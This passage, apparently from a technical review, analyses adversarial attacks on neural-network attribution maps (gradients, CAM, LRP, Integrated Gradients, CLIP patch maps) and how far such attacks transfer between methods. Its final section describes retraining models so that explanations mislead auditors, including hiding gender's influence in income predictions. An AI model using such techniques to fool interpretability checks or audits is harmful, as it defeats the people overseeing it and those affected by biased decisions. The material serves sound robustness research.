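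Each method needed its own version of the attack. The attack on the gradient method replaced the slope of ReLU with a function whose derivative is not zero, for the same reason that other attackers use softplus. MASK is itself an optimisation, so the attack alternated between updating the mask and updating the image. For RTS, matching the final map was not enough, so the attack also included a term for the encoder's output.

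On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack changed the label to the chosen class at least 96 percent of the time for every method, on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. The attribution maps looked like those of the original photographs.

To test transfer, they took images built to deceive one method and computed the other methods' maps of these images on ResNet. The table gives the average absolute difference per pixel between each map and the map of the unaltered photograph. A small difference means the attack succeeded. The last row shows projected gradient descent (PGD), an ordinary attack on the label that ignores attribution maps.

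| Source method | Gradient | CAM | RTS | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| CAM | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| RTS | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| MASK | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| None (PGD) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Images that kept the gradient map normal scored 0.22 to 0.24 on the other three methods, close to the 0.22 to 0.28 scored by images from the attack that ignored maps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks seem to transfer poorly between methods.

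That is a fair summary of the gradient row, but the rest of the table is more mixed. The columns are not directly comparable, because even the ordinary attack moves a gradient map by only 0.10, probably because most of its pixels score near zero. A fairer comparison is the share of the ordinary attack's damage that a transferred attack avoids, relative to what a direct attack avoids. If $P_B$ is the distance under PGD, $D_B$ the distance under a direct attack and $T_{A\to B}$ the distance under an attack on method $A$, this share is

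$$\frac{P_B - T_{A\to B}}{P_B - D_B}$$

It is 100 percent if the transferred attack is as well hidden as a direct one, and 0 if it is no better hidden than a PGD attack. A negative value means that the attack is easier to detect in the receiving map than a PGD attack would be.

| Source method | Gradient | CAM | RTS | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | −12% | −10% | 32% |
| CAM | 17% | 100% | 43% | 53% |
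| RTS | 0% | 29% | 100% | 42% |
| MASK | −33% | −71% | −248% | 100% |

The gradient column is imprecise, since a difference of 0.01 there equals 17 percentage points. Attacks on CAM achieved about half the possible concealment on MASK and RTS. Attacks on RTS also helped somewhat on CAM and MASK. Attacks on MASK made every other method's maps worse, and RTS maps far worse. RTS maps are almost binary, so a distance of 0.74 means roughly three quarters of the pixels switched between important and unimportant. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this result.

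### Each method uses part of the information

They attribute the low transfer to each attribution method describing only one aspect of the network's behavior. The gradient method uses derivatives at the input, CAM uses deep feature maps, and MASK uses the relation between input and prediction. RTS relies on its encoder and on what it learned in training. To fool one method, an attacker therefore has to control only the aspect that method uses.

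The formulas make this concrete. The maps explain the predicted class, so when the label changes from $c_0$ to $c$, each method starts explaining a different output. To keep the gradient map normal, the attacker needs

$$|\nabla f_c(x+\delta)| \approx |\nabla f_{c_0}(x)|$$

at every pixel. For CAM, with final-layer weights $w_{k,c}$ and feature maps $A_k$, the requirement is

$$\sum_k w_{k,c}\, A_k(x+\delta) \approx \sum_k w_{k,c_0}\, A_k(x)$$

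at every position. An attacker can meet the gradient condition partly by pushing the image across nearby kinks, which hardly changes the feature maps. The CAM heatmap then looks about as abnormal as it would after PGD, and the table shows just that: 0.24 against 0.22.

The partial success of CAM attacks on MASK also has a plausible cause. By the formula Zhang and colleagues give, the entries of the CAM heatmap add up to the class score, apart from a constant, although they write that CAM neglects the relation between input and prediction. If the heatmap for the new class has the same shape as the old one, the evidence for both classes is in the same place. Covering that region should then lower the new score, so MASK would find roughly the same region as before. This reasoning is only approximate, because each position in the last feature maps responds to a large part of the image. RTS and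 CAM both use the deep features of a ResNet, which may explain why attacks on each partly carry over to the other.

As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues note that the gradient method resisted their attack best, and they argue that gradient-based methods tie the map to the prediction. They prove an inequality for Integrated Gradients that follows from the way its entries add up. If both maps explain the same output $f$ from the same baseline, then

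$$\sum_i \big|\mathrm{IG}_i(x+\delta) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)\big| \;\ge\; \big|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big|$$

so an attacker who changes the probability of a class must also change its map. But a probability can change by at most 1, and spread over 150,000 values that is far too little to see. If the user looks at the map for whichever class the model predicts, even this obstacle can vanish. The network was almost certain of the original label and is almost certain of the new one, so the two maps can have the same total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint may be loose.

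### Making a dog's map look like a cat's

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, tested transfer without changing the label, and published the experiment again in their shorter 2020 paper. They used the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues on VGG-16 and 100 ImageNet photographs, with four methods: the saliency map, guided backpropagation, LRP and Integrated Gradients. Let $\hat x$ be the photograph that supplies the target. For a measure of similarity $m$, they scored an attack on method $A$ by how much closer it brought method $B$'s map to $B$'s own map of $\hat x$:

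$$m\big(B(\hat x),\, B(x+\delta_A)\big) - m\big(B(\hat x),\, B(x)\big)$$

A score of 0 means that the attack brought the map no closer to the target. Direct attacks, where $A$ and $B$ are the same, worked well on all four methods:

| Method attacked | Rise in Pearson correlation | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
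| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |

In the main transfer test, Rieger and Hansen attacked guided backpropagation and then computed LRP maps for the altered photographs. They plotted each photograph's score under guided backpropagation against its score under LRP, so the points would lie on the diagonal if the attack transferred fully. For most photographs, the correlation with the target map and the overlap with the target's top pixels rose less under LRP, and Rieger and Hansen describe the attack as performing much worse on that method.

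For each attacked method (Integrated Gradients, the saliency map, LRP and guided backpropagation), the appendix has a set of these plots comparing the scores on that method with those on the others. Rieger and Hansen conclude that attacks do not transfer well between explanation methods in general, in line with Zhang and colleagues. They report no averages for individual pairs of methods, so the plots give no figure for how much of a targeted attack on the saliency map carries over to Integrated Gradients.

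The attacks on guided backpropagation changed the images more than twice as much, in mean squared terms, as the attacks that succeeded directly on LRP. Their perturbations were therefore large enough to reach the target on LRP, but they changed the images in the wrong direction. By contrast, the attacks on the saliency map changed the images only about a quarter as much as direct attacks on Integrated Gradients did, so a poor result on Integrated Gradients could partly reflect the smaller perturbations.

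### Why guided backpropagation and LRP react differently

The two methods treat a kink very differently. Dombrowski and colleagues, whose setup Rieger and Hansen followed, used an LRP rule for all layers but the first that passes relevance only through positive weights. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i W_{ji}^+}{\sum_k a_k W_{jk}^+}\, R_j$$

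where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero. A neuron that has only just switched on has an activation near zero, so it receives almost no relevance. The gradient and guided backpropagation give it full weight as soon as it switches on.

The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows the difference. For positive inputs, a network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. As before, the attack moves the input from $(1.02, 1.00)$ to $(1.00, 1.02)$. This calculation uses the positive-weight rule in both layers.

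| Method | Before | After | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| ε-LRP | (1.02, 0) | (0, 1.02) | 1 |
| LRP with positive weights | (0.02, 0.98) | (0, 1) | 0.0002 |

An attack on guided backpropagation that exploits this kink transfers completely to the saliency map and to ε-LRP, which equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, but it has practically no effect on LRP with positive weights. Whether attacks on gradients carry over to LRP therefore depends on which LRP rule is used. Rieger and Hansen's results show that LRP with positive weights is still open to direct attack, but the attacker has to change the activations substantially.

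### Disturbing a map is easier than steering it

The choice of goal matters even if two methods are closely related. Suppose the original map, the target map and the map after a transferred attack are all perpendicular to one another. The attacked map's cosine distance from the original is then 1, so the attack has transferred strongly by the measure of Wang and colleagues, but its similarity to the target is still 0, so the attack has not transferred at all by the measure of Rieger and Hansen.

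More generally, let $\tau$ be the difference between the target and the receiving method's original map, $\Delta B$ the change that the attack causes in that map, and $\theta$ the angle between them. The attack brings the map closer to the target only if

$$\cos\theta > \frac{\|\Delta B\|}{2\,\|\tau\|}$$

A change as long as $\tau$ brings the map closer to the target only if it points within 60 degrees of the target's direction. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so a large change that isn't aimed at the target moves the map further from it.

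The same condition applies to an attacker who wants to keep a map normal while changing the label. PGD already moves the receiving method's map away from the original. The extra changes that keep the source method's map normal help on the receiving method only if they also move its map back toward the original. If they move it in another direction, it ends up further from the original than after PGD alone, as the RTS maps did for images built to attack MASK. (The exact angle is different for the absolute differences that Zhang and colleagues measured.) Those images changed the RTS maps by 0.74, which would be the clearest transfer in the table by the measure of Wang and colleagues but was the worst failure for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

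A targeted attack also leaves less freedom. To first order, an attack on method $A$ that reaches its target exactly must satisfy

$$\bar H_A\,\delta = A(\hat x) - A(x)$$

where $\bar H_A$ is the averaged Hessian. If $\bar H_A$ is invertible, only one $\delta$ does this, and the attacker has no room left to steer $B$. An untargeted attacker can use any direction to which the source map is very sensitive, and it is enough for the receiving map to be sensitive to it too.

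A targeted attack on the saliency map faces a further obstacle in transferring to Integrated Gradients. It can match every gradient and still miss its target, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the photograph's pixels, measured from the baseline. Suppose the model's Hessian is the same everywhere, which is the most favourable case, and the altered dog photograph has exactly the same gradient as the cat photograph. The SmoothGrad maps then match, and so do the average gradients inside Integrated Gradients. But the altered photograph's pixels still show a dog, so its Integrated Gradients map cannot match the cat's except where the two photographs happen to agree.

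Wang and colleagues do illustrate a targeted attack on the saliency map that they say had a similar effect on Integrated Gradients, but this is only one example. The attack could change each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels.

### Hiding a patch from two methods

An attacker with a less demanding goal may have more success against a second method. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, placed a square patch in the corner of each photograph and optimised its pixels until the classifier predicted a wrong class. The patch covers about 8 percent of the image and can have any colours. Only the patch changes, so it must cause the error, and a good attribution map ought to highlight it.

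They then added a penalty on the Grad-CAM heatmap inside the patch. They tested this on GAIN, a classifier trained with extra supervision to produce better Grad-CAM maps, with photographs from PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 kinds of object. The receiving method was occlusion, which slides a small black box over the image. The table gives the share of each heatmap that lies inside the patch.

| Patch | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |
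|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial patch | 37.9% | 80.4% |
| Patch optimised to stay hidden from Grad-CAM | 3.2% | 31.6% |

Both kinds of patch forced the chosen class in about 94 percent of cases, so hiding the patch did not make it less effective. The hidden patch's share of the heatmap fell by 92 percent on Grad-CAM and by 61 percent on occlusion.

Subramanya and colleagues describe the patch as hidden from both methods, which overstates the result for occlusion. A uniform heatmap would put 8.2 percent of its total inside the patch, and occlusion still put nearly four times that much there. A user would probably still notice the patch, though less easily. Even so, the attack transferred considerably between methods of different kinds, and the result resembles the partial transfer from CAM to MASK. The attacker only needs to darken one known region, and the rest of the map can take any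 form.

### Which explanations the experiments separate

The four experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Label | The attack transfers if the receiving map ... | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | kept | moves away from the original | gradients and averages of gradients |
| Zhang and colleagues | changed | stays near the original | gradient, CAM, MASK, RTS |
| Rieger and Hansen | kept | approaches a chosen map | saliency map, guided backpropagation, LRP, Integrated Gradients |
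| Subramanya and colleagues | changed | leaves the patch dark | Grad-CAM, occlusion |

Attacks don't fail to transfer simply because the receiving methods are hard to manipulate. Direct attacks succeeded on all eight methods that Zhang and colleagues and Rieger and Hansen tested between them (counting the plain gradient twice). Zhang and colleagues could even push maps towards a random rectangle or circle. For CAM, the attacked maps were on average 0.04 from this target and 0.50 from the original map. The gradient method was harder to manipulate, with average distances of 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the original.

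The table by Zhang and colleagues shows that the kind of method matters. The goal, the network and the perturbation limit are the same throughout, yet the share that transfers ranges from about half to far below zero. The table includes only one method based on the input gradient, so it does not show whether the attack would transfer between methods of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues say that their attack extends to SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and LRP, but they did not test whether an image built for one of these works on another.

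The evidence that the goal matters is less direct. Wang and colleagues found that targeted and untargeted attacks disturbed the receiving maps by nearly the same amount, so the attacker's objective seems to matter less than the experimenter's measure of success. The cleanest test would compare the saliency map and Integrated Gradients on one network, measuring both distance from the original and similarity to the target. Rieger and Hansen measured similarity to the target for this pair, but they used a different network from Wang and colleagues and did not report an average.

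Rieger and Hansen hypothesise that attacks transfer poorly because the attacks "exploit locally high variances in the gradient landscape", meaning that the gradient changes sharply over short distances. This could well apply to the saliency map and SmoothGrad, which evaluate the gradient in different places. It fits LRP with positive weights less well, since that method does not use the input gradient. Rieger and Hansen did not test this explanation, since they neither measured the variance of the gradient nor repeated their experiment on a smoother network.

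Rieger and Hansen's hypothesis also seems to contradict that of Wang and colleagues. If rough gradients stop attacks from transferring, a smoother network should make transfer easier, but Wang and colleagues expect it to make transfer less likely. Both can be right if Rieger and Hansen mean the share of an attack that carries over and Wang and colleagues mean the absolute damage to the second map. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that lowering $\beta$ in a softplus network, which smooths it, made its gradient maps look more like those of LRP and guided backpropagation. This supports the idea that smoothing brings different methods closer together.

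## Transfer in text classifiers, chest radiographs and attacks without model access

The transfer experiments so far used everyday photographs and gave the attacker full access to the network's gradients. Text is a harder case for the theory, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. The chest radiograph experiments include average scores for a targeted attack transferred from Integrated Gradients to the saliency map, which the ImageNet experiments lacked.

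### Word substitutions that carry over

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) attacked attribution maps by swapping words. A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attribution map has one score per word.

The attack uses only the classifier's outputs and maps. It ranks the words by how much the map changes when each one is blanked out. Then it works down the ranking, and for each word it collects 15 near-synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech, and substitutes the one that changes the map most without changing the label. It stops after replacing a set share of the words, at most 40 percent.

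Ivankay and colleagues trained a convolutional network, two LSTMs (one with an attention layer) and the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on five datasets of news articles and reviews. They attacked saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and attention weights, which set how strongly a network draws on each word. In one news story about a US base, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", "location" with "places" and "Romania" with "Rumania". The Pearson correlation between the Integrated Gradients maps before and after the attack fell to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

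To test transfer, Ivankay and colleagues ran the altered texts through other classifiers and other attribution methods. They used replacing random words with random synonyms as the lower baseline and direct attacks as the upper one. With about 10 percent of the words changed, transferred attacks lowered the correlation more than random substitution did, in some cases by about 0.4, but much less than direct attacks did. Ivankay and colleagues discuss transfer across classifiers and across methods together, so some of the gap between transferred and direct attacks may come from the change of classifier rather than the change of method.

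They also built "semi-universal" attack policies. They attacked half of the test texts, using every classifier and method, and counted which replacement each word received most often. They sorted these replacements by frequency into a fixed list. In the news data it starts with "reuters" → "goldman", "said" → "avowed" and "new" → "nouvelle", and in the film reviews with "movie" → "cinematographic". To attack a new text, the attacker goes down the list and replaces every listed word that the text contains, up to the limit. This step needs no access to the classifier or its maps, and it lowered the correlation more than random substitution did. However, the list came from attacks on the same classifiers and methods that they then tested, so the target was not entirely unknown.

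### Why a word swap is not a small step

The first-order account multiplies the Hessian at the original input by the perturbation $\delta$, which in text is the change in a word's embedding. This works if the Hessian hardly changes between the original and perturbed inputs. That is a reasonable assumption when a pixel moves by two brightness levels, but not when one word replaces another. The points between two words' embeddings don't correspond to any word, so training does little to control the classifier's behaviour there. The attacker also has at most 15 choices of $\delta$ per word, so can't move the embedding in the direction to which a method is most sensitive.

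"Near" also means something different in text. Ivankay and colleagues chose synonyms using a separate set of embeddings, adjusted to place synonyms close together. Two words that are close in that set may be far apart in the classifier's own embeddings, and a bound of the form $H^*\|\delta\|$ then allows a large change even if the classifier is smooth.

Some attacks on text don't require the classifier to have curvature. Suppose a linear classifier scores a five-word sentence, and the Integrated Gradients scores of the words are (2.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). The attacker replaces the first word with a synonym that scores 0.2. The total falls from 3.0 to 1.2, so the label stays positive, but the correlation between the original and new maps is 0.10. Gradient × input changes in the same way, so the attack transfers completely between these two methods even though the Hessian is zero everywhere.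 The saliency map doesn't change. The new Integrated Gradients map is also correct, because the sentence no longer contains the word the classifier relied on.

The corresponding term in the formula for Integrated Gradients was usually small for photographs, but it can be the largest term for text, which may explain part of the success of the fixed lists. If "Reuters" is a strong cue for a news classifier, removing it should change any map that gave the word a high score.

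A follow-up by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, adapts the idea of a Lipschitz constant to discrete text. For an original text $s$ and an altered text $\tilde s$ with the same label, it defines

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\; \frac{d\big(A(\tilde s),\, A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde s,\, s)}$$

where $A$ is the attribution map, $d$ is a distance based on correlation, and $d_s$ is the difference in meaning according to a language model that encodes whole sentences. A large $k$ means that a slight change in meaning can cause a large change in the map. For the sentence "press the delete key", the older attack had produced "newspaper the delete key", with a correlation of 0.6 and $k = 1.1$. The new attack takes its candidates from a model that predicts missing words from context. It produced "hit the delete key", with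 a correlation of −0.05 and $k = 30$.

This constant measures how smooth the map is relative to meaning, and the input Hessian does not bound it. The follow-up also suggests that the first paper's direct attacks underestimated the maximum effect of an attack, since the new attack usually raised the estimate of $k$ by 30 to 50 percent when measured by meaning. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues did not test whether the stronger attack transfers.

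### Two attacks on chest radiographs

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, trained a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 to detect five conditions in chest radiographs and tested seven attribution methods on them. (The first author is not the Zhang of the 2018 attack on ImageNet classifiers.) The seven methods include saliency × input, which is another name for gradient × input; Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by guided backpropagation; and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image.

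They used two attacks with opposite goals. The sensitivity attack, which an earlier version of the paper calls a test of relevance, is meant to change the prediction while keeping the map the same. The robustness attack is meant to keep the prediction the same while shifting the map towards a square in the top right corner. To test transfer, they optimised each attack against Integrated Gradients and then computed the other six methods' maps for the same altered radiographs.

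They report three measures:

- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random radiograph with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two maps. Identical maps score 1.
- Prediction–saliency correlation (PSC) is the Pearson correlation, across images, between the size of the change in the prediction and the size of the change in the map. They regard a value above 0.5 as high.

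For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the sensitivity attack cut the AUC from 0.83 to 0.00 on both networks. The table shows how similar each map is to the map of the unaltered radiograph, with the result of a direct attack in brackets.

| Method | SSIM, ResNet-152 | PSC, ResNet-152 | SSIM, DenseNet-121 | PSC, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (source) | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
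| Saliency map | 0.75 (0.77) | 0.32 | 0.75 (0.77) | 0.34 |
| Saliency × input | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.34 | 0.73 (0.78) | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 (0.82) | 0.13 | 0.62 (0.82) | 0.32 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.85 (0.87) | 0.09 | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.30 | 0.83 (0.80) | 0.27 |
| XRAI | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.27 | 0.81 (0.78) | 0.25 |

Most maps stayed nearly as close to the original as under a direct attack. This may not be due to transfer, because the comparison lacks an ordinary attack on the prediction, which might have left the maps equally similar. Keeping the map stable is also probably easier with the radiograph classifiers than in the 2018 ImageNet experiment. They have a separate output for each condition, so the map explains the same output before and after the attack, whereas the ImageNet maps switched to a new class.

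PSC is inconclusive because it doesn't account for the size of the changes. If an attack altered every map by the same large amount, the changes would have no correlation with the predictions. In the robustness attack the predictions barely move, so a PSC near 0 provides very little information about the maps.

### A targeted attack that transfers

The robustness attack is an attribution attack in the usual sense. The average AUC stayed at 0.88. The table shows each map's average similarity to the attacker's square across the five conditions.

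| Method | ResNet-152, transferred | ResNet-152, direct | DenseNet-121, transferred | DenseNet-121, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Saliency × input | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| XRAI | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

On Integrated Gradients itself, the attack reached 0.93 on both networks. (The direct result of 0.88 for the saliency map on DenseNet-121 may be a misprint, since the figure for each of the five conditions is 0.94.)

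An attack on Integrated Gradients therefore made the saliency map match the attacker's target almost as well as a direct attack did. Rieger and Hansen had concluded that targeted attacks transfer poorly in general, and the radiograph results are good evidence against that for this pair of methods. The target probably matters a lot, because Rieger and Hansen's attacker had to reproduce the entire map of a second photograph, which differs from method to method, while a bright square is the same target for every method. To brighten the corner of an Integrated Gradients map, the attacker must make the average gradient large there, which is likely to increase the gradient at the image itself too.

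SmoothGrad behaved quite differently, because the transferred attack changed its map a lot but not towards the square. The map's similarity to the original was 0.58 on ResNet-152 and 0.62 on DenseNet-121, not far above the 0.51 after a direct attack. This fits Wang and colleagues' result, in which an attack on the saliency map disturbed SmoothGrad as much as a direct attack did.

These figures have no noise floor, and Zhang, Chao and colleagues do not report how similar the original maps were to the square. Some of the lower scores, such as Grad-CAM's 0.60, could therefore partly reflect a resemblance that existed before the attack. This is less of a concern for the saliency map, because the attacked map's similarity to the original fell to 0.44 on ResNet-152 and 0.50 on DenseNet-121.

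They attribute the robustness failures to a lack of second-order smoothness (a large input Hessian) and suggest smoothing it during training. They did not compare networks of different smoothness, so the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The experiment does support their warning that several maps can agree and all be misleading.

They also attacked a commercial research prototype without access to its architecture or weights. They used three of their own networks to make perturbations meant to change the prediction but preserve the map. The prototype's AUC fell by 8.6 percent, and the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88. This is weak evidence that the concealment carried over to another model, because the attack affected the prototype's predictions much less than those of the networks whose AUC fell almost to 0. A perturbation that has little effect on a model's predictions should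 also have little effect on its maps.

In a separate test, two radiologists tried to pick the altered image in each of 270 pairs of radiographs. One was right in 23 percent of cases and the other in 45 percent, while guessing would give about 50 percent. The first radiologist scored so far below chance that they may have noticed a difference but misjudged which image was altered.

### Attacks that use only predictions and maps

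The text attack worked without gradients. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Tamam, 2022) did the same for images with an evolutionary search, which tries many random variations and builds on those that work best. The search needs only the class scores and the attribution map, and it can make that map resemble a chosen one. eXIAA (Pesce and colleagues, 2025) goes further by building the altered image in a single step.

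eXIAA first finds the class that the model considers second most likely, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog. It takes the photograph to which the model assigns that class most confidently and computes its attribution map. It then selects the pixel values with the highest positive scores and blends them into the dog photograph at the same positions:

$$\hat x_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar x_i$$

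where $\bar x$ is the cat photograph. The other pixel values stay as they were. With $\alpha = 0.06$, a value can change by at most about 15 brightness levels.

Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using one photograph from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The attribution methods were saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several baselines. They evaluated each altered image only with the method that had selected its pixels, so the eXIAA results are evidence about direct attacks, not transfer.

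They express the change as the sum of absolute differences between the maps, divided by the total size of the original map. The table shows the results for $\alpha = 0.06$ and the top 20 percent of positive scores:

| Network | Method | eXIAA | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Saliency map | 69% | 58% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 67% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 | Saliency map | 85% | 49% |
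| ViT-B/16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 129% | 69% |

The model's confidence in its original class changed by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average. But on ResNet-18, noise alone produced more than four fifths of the effect. With the top 1 percent of pixels, noise did slightly more damage to DeepLIFT SHAP than the attack at every value of $\alpha$. The measure also counts changes of scale, so doubling every score would register as a 100 percent change even though the pixel ranking stayed the same.

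These results are consistent with the account based on smoothness. The attacker computes no gradients, but a saliency map is itself a gradient, so it can change only if the gradient does. However, the results challenge the idea that an attacker has to search for a rare direction in which the gradient changes sharply. On ResNet-18, a crude blend or plain noise is enough to change the map, which suggests that the map is sensitive in a great many directions.

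ViT-B/16 was more vulnerable to eXIAA than ResNet-18, even though it has no kinks. Its gradient may still change direction quickly, but Pesce and colleagues did not measure curvature, so the comparison does not show that this explains the difference.

### Vision transformers

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* tests transfer on CLIP models whose vision transformers divide an image into patches. The source map gives the cosine similarity between each patch's embedding and the embedding of a text such as "bench". The attack, X-Shift, moves the embeddings of high-scoring patches towards that of another text, such as "ground", while keeping the prediction fixed. Unlike eXIAA, it uses the model's gradients.

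The paper tests transfer between models by computing the same kind of map on a different CLIP model. The table gives the number of patches ranked highest both before and after the attack, divided by the number ranked highest at either time. A value of 1 means the top patches did not change.

| Attack built on | Map from ViT-L/14 | Map from ViT-B/16 | Map from ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
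| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Attacks built on ViT-B/32 changed the map from ViT-B/16 about as much as the one from ViT-B/32. Attacks built on ViT-L/14 had much less effect on the other two models. The results don't include random noise for comparison, so even the stronger effects could partly reflect a general sensitivity to perturbation.

There is less evidence for transfer between attribution methods. The paper shows example heatmaps from ScoreCAM, RISE and a gradient-based method, and describes all three as drifting under the attack, but gives no averages. It also notes that these methods tend to produce diffuse maps for CLIP even on unaltered images.

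An ablation raises a further doubt. X-Shift without the main term that redirects the map left a top-patch overlap of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the complete attack. The paper describes this as negligible drift, but the lower overlap means the reduced attack disturbed the top patches more.

Shared gradients could not explain such transfer in any case, at least not as they do for Integrated Gradients and the saliency map, because the patch–text map contains no gradient. Like CAM, it changes with the first derivatives of the network's internal features.

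Results from convolutional networks may not hold for transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight architectures, without attacking them, and finds that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. For example, CAM methods had limited robustness on transformers with global attention. The floor and the ceiling for transfer therefore have to be measured again on each architecture.

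## Changing the model instead of the input

An attribution attack that changes the input needs control over that input. A company that submits a model for audit may not control which inputs the auditor tests, but it can retrain the model so that its attribution maps mislead while its predictions barely change. The effect extends to inputs the company has never seen.

Retraining usually adds a second term to the training loss:

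$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights. The second term is small when the maps from one chosen method look the way the attacker wants. That method is now the source method.

### Image classifiers

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained three ImageNet classifiers with either LRP or Grad-CAM as the source method. Of their three penalties, one pushes the maps to highlight the frame of every picture, and the other two resemble the top-k and mass-center attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues.

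Heo and colleagues then counted how many of 10,000 validation images had a successfully altered map, using thresholds they had set by looking at examples. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Penalty | Source | LRP altered | Grad-CAM altered | Gradient altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | LRP | 83% | 42% | 81% |
| Frame | Grad-CAM | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| Top-k | LRP | 62% | 46% | 19% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 5% | 100% | 0% |
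| Centre of mass | LRP | 63% | 66% | 50% |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 1% | 67% | 0% |

Accuracy fell from 76.1 percent to between 73.0 and 74.7 percent. All the maps in the table come from a layer near the end of the network, so "gradient" here means the gradient with respect to internal features, not pixels.

Training against LRP carried over to the other two methods, but training against Grad-CAM hardly did. The other two networks mostly show the same asymmetry, with some large exceptions. On DenseNet-121, the frame penalty on Grad-CAM altered 92 percent of the gradient maps, and on VGG-19, the frame penalty on LRP altered fewer than 1 percent of the Grad-CAM maps. Heo and colleagues think the transfer occurs partly because the methods all use gradients, but they leave the asymmetry unexplained. The table also lacks a baseline, such as the rates for a network retrained without the penalty.

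Rieger and Hansen found little transfer for input attacks. They contrast those attacks with the ones in this experiment, which they say "generalize to all the considered explanation methods". That description is reasonable for training against LRP but not for training against Grad-CAM.

Another, targeted penalty trains the model to swap the "African elephant" and "fire engine" maps in composite pictures that contain both. On VGG-19, training against LRP swapped about 95 percent of the LRP maps and 96.5 percent of the Grad-CAM maps. On ResNet-50, it swapped 75 to 90 percent of the Grad-CAM maps but only about a third of the LRP maps, and on DenseNet-121 it failed on both. Training against Grad-CAM never swapped more than 1 percent of the LRP maps.

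Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what the network relies on, which could make the new maps correct. They took a DenseNet-121 trained against Grad-CAM and disturbed parts of the image in order of importance. When they took the order from the original network's map, the predictions of the original and retrained networks deteriorated almost identically. With the order from the new map, the predictions deteriorated less than with a random order, so the new map poorly reflected what even the retrained network relied on.

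### Hiding a sensitive feature

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) worked with tables of personal data, where an auditor might look for the influence of gender, race or age. They retrained small networks with a penalty on the derivative of the loss with respect to one such feature, averaged over the training examples. This derivative is the only attribution method the penalty uses.

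They then ranked the features by importance under six methods. The table shows how gender ranked in the Adult income dataset. Rank 13 is last.

| Method | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | People with gender in the top five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5.3 |
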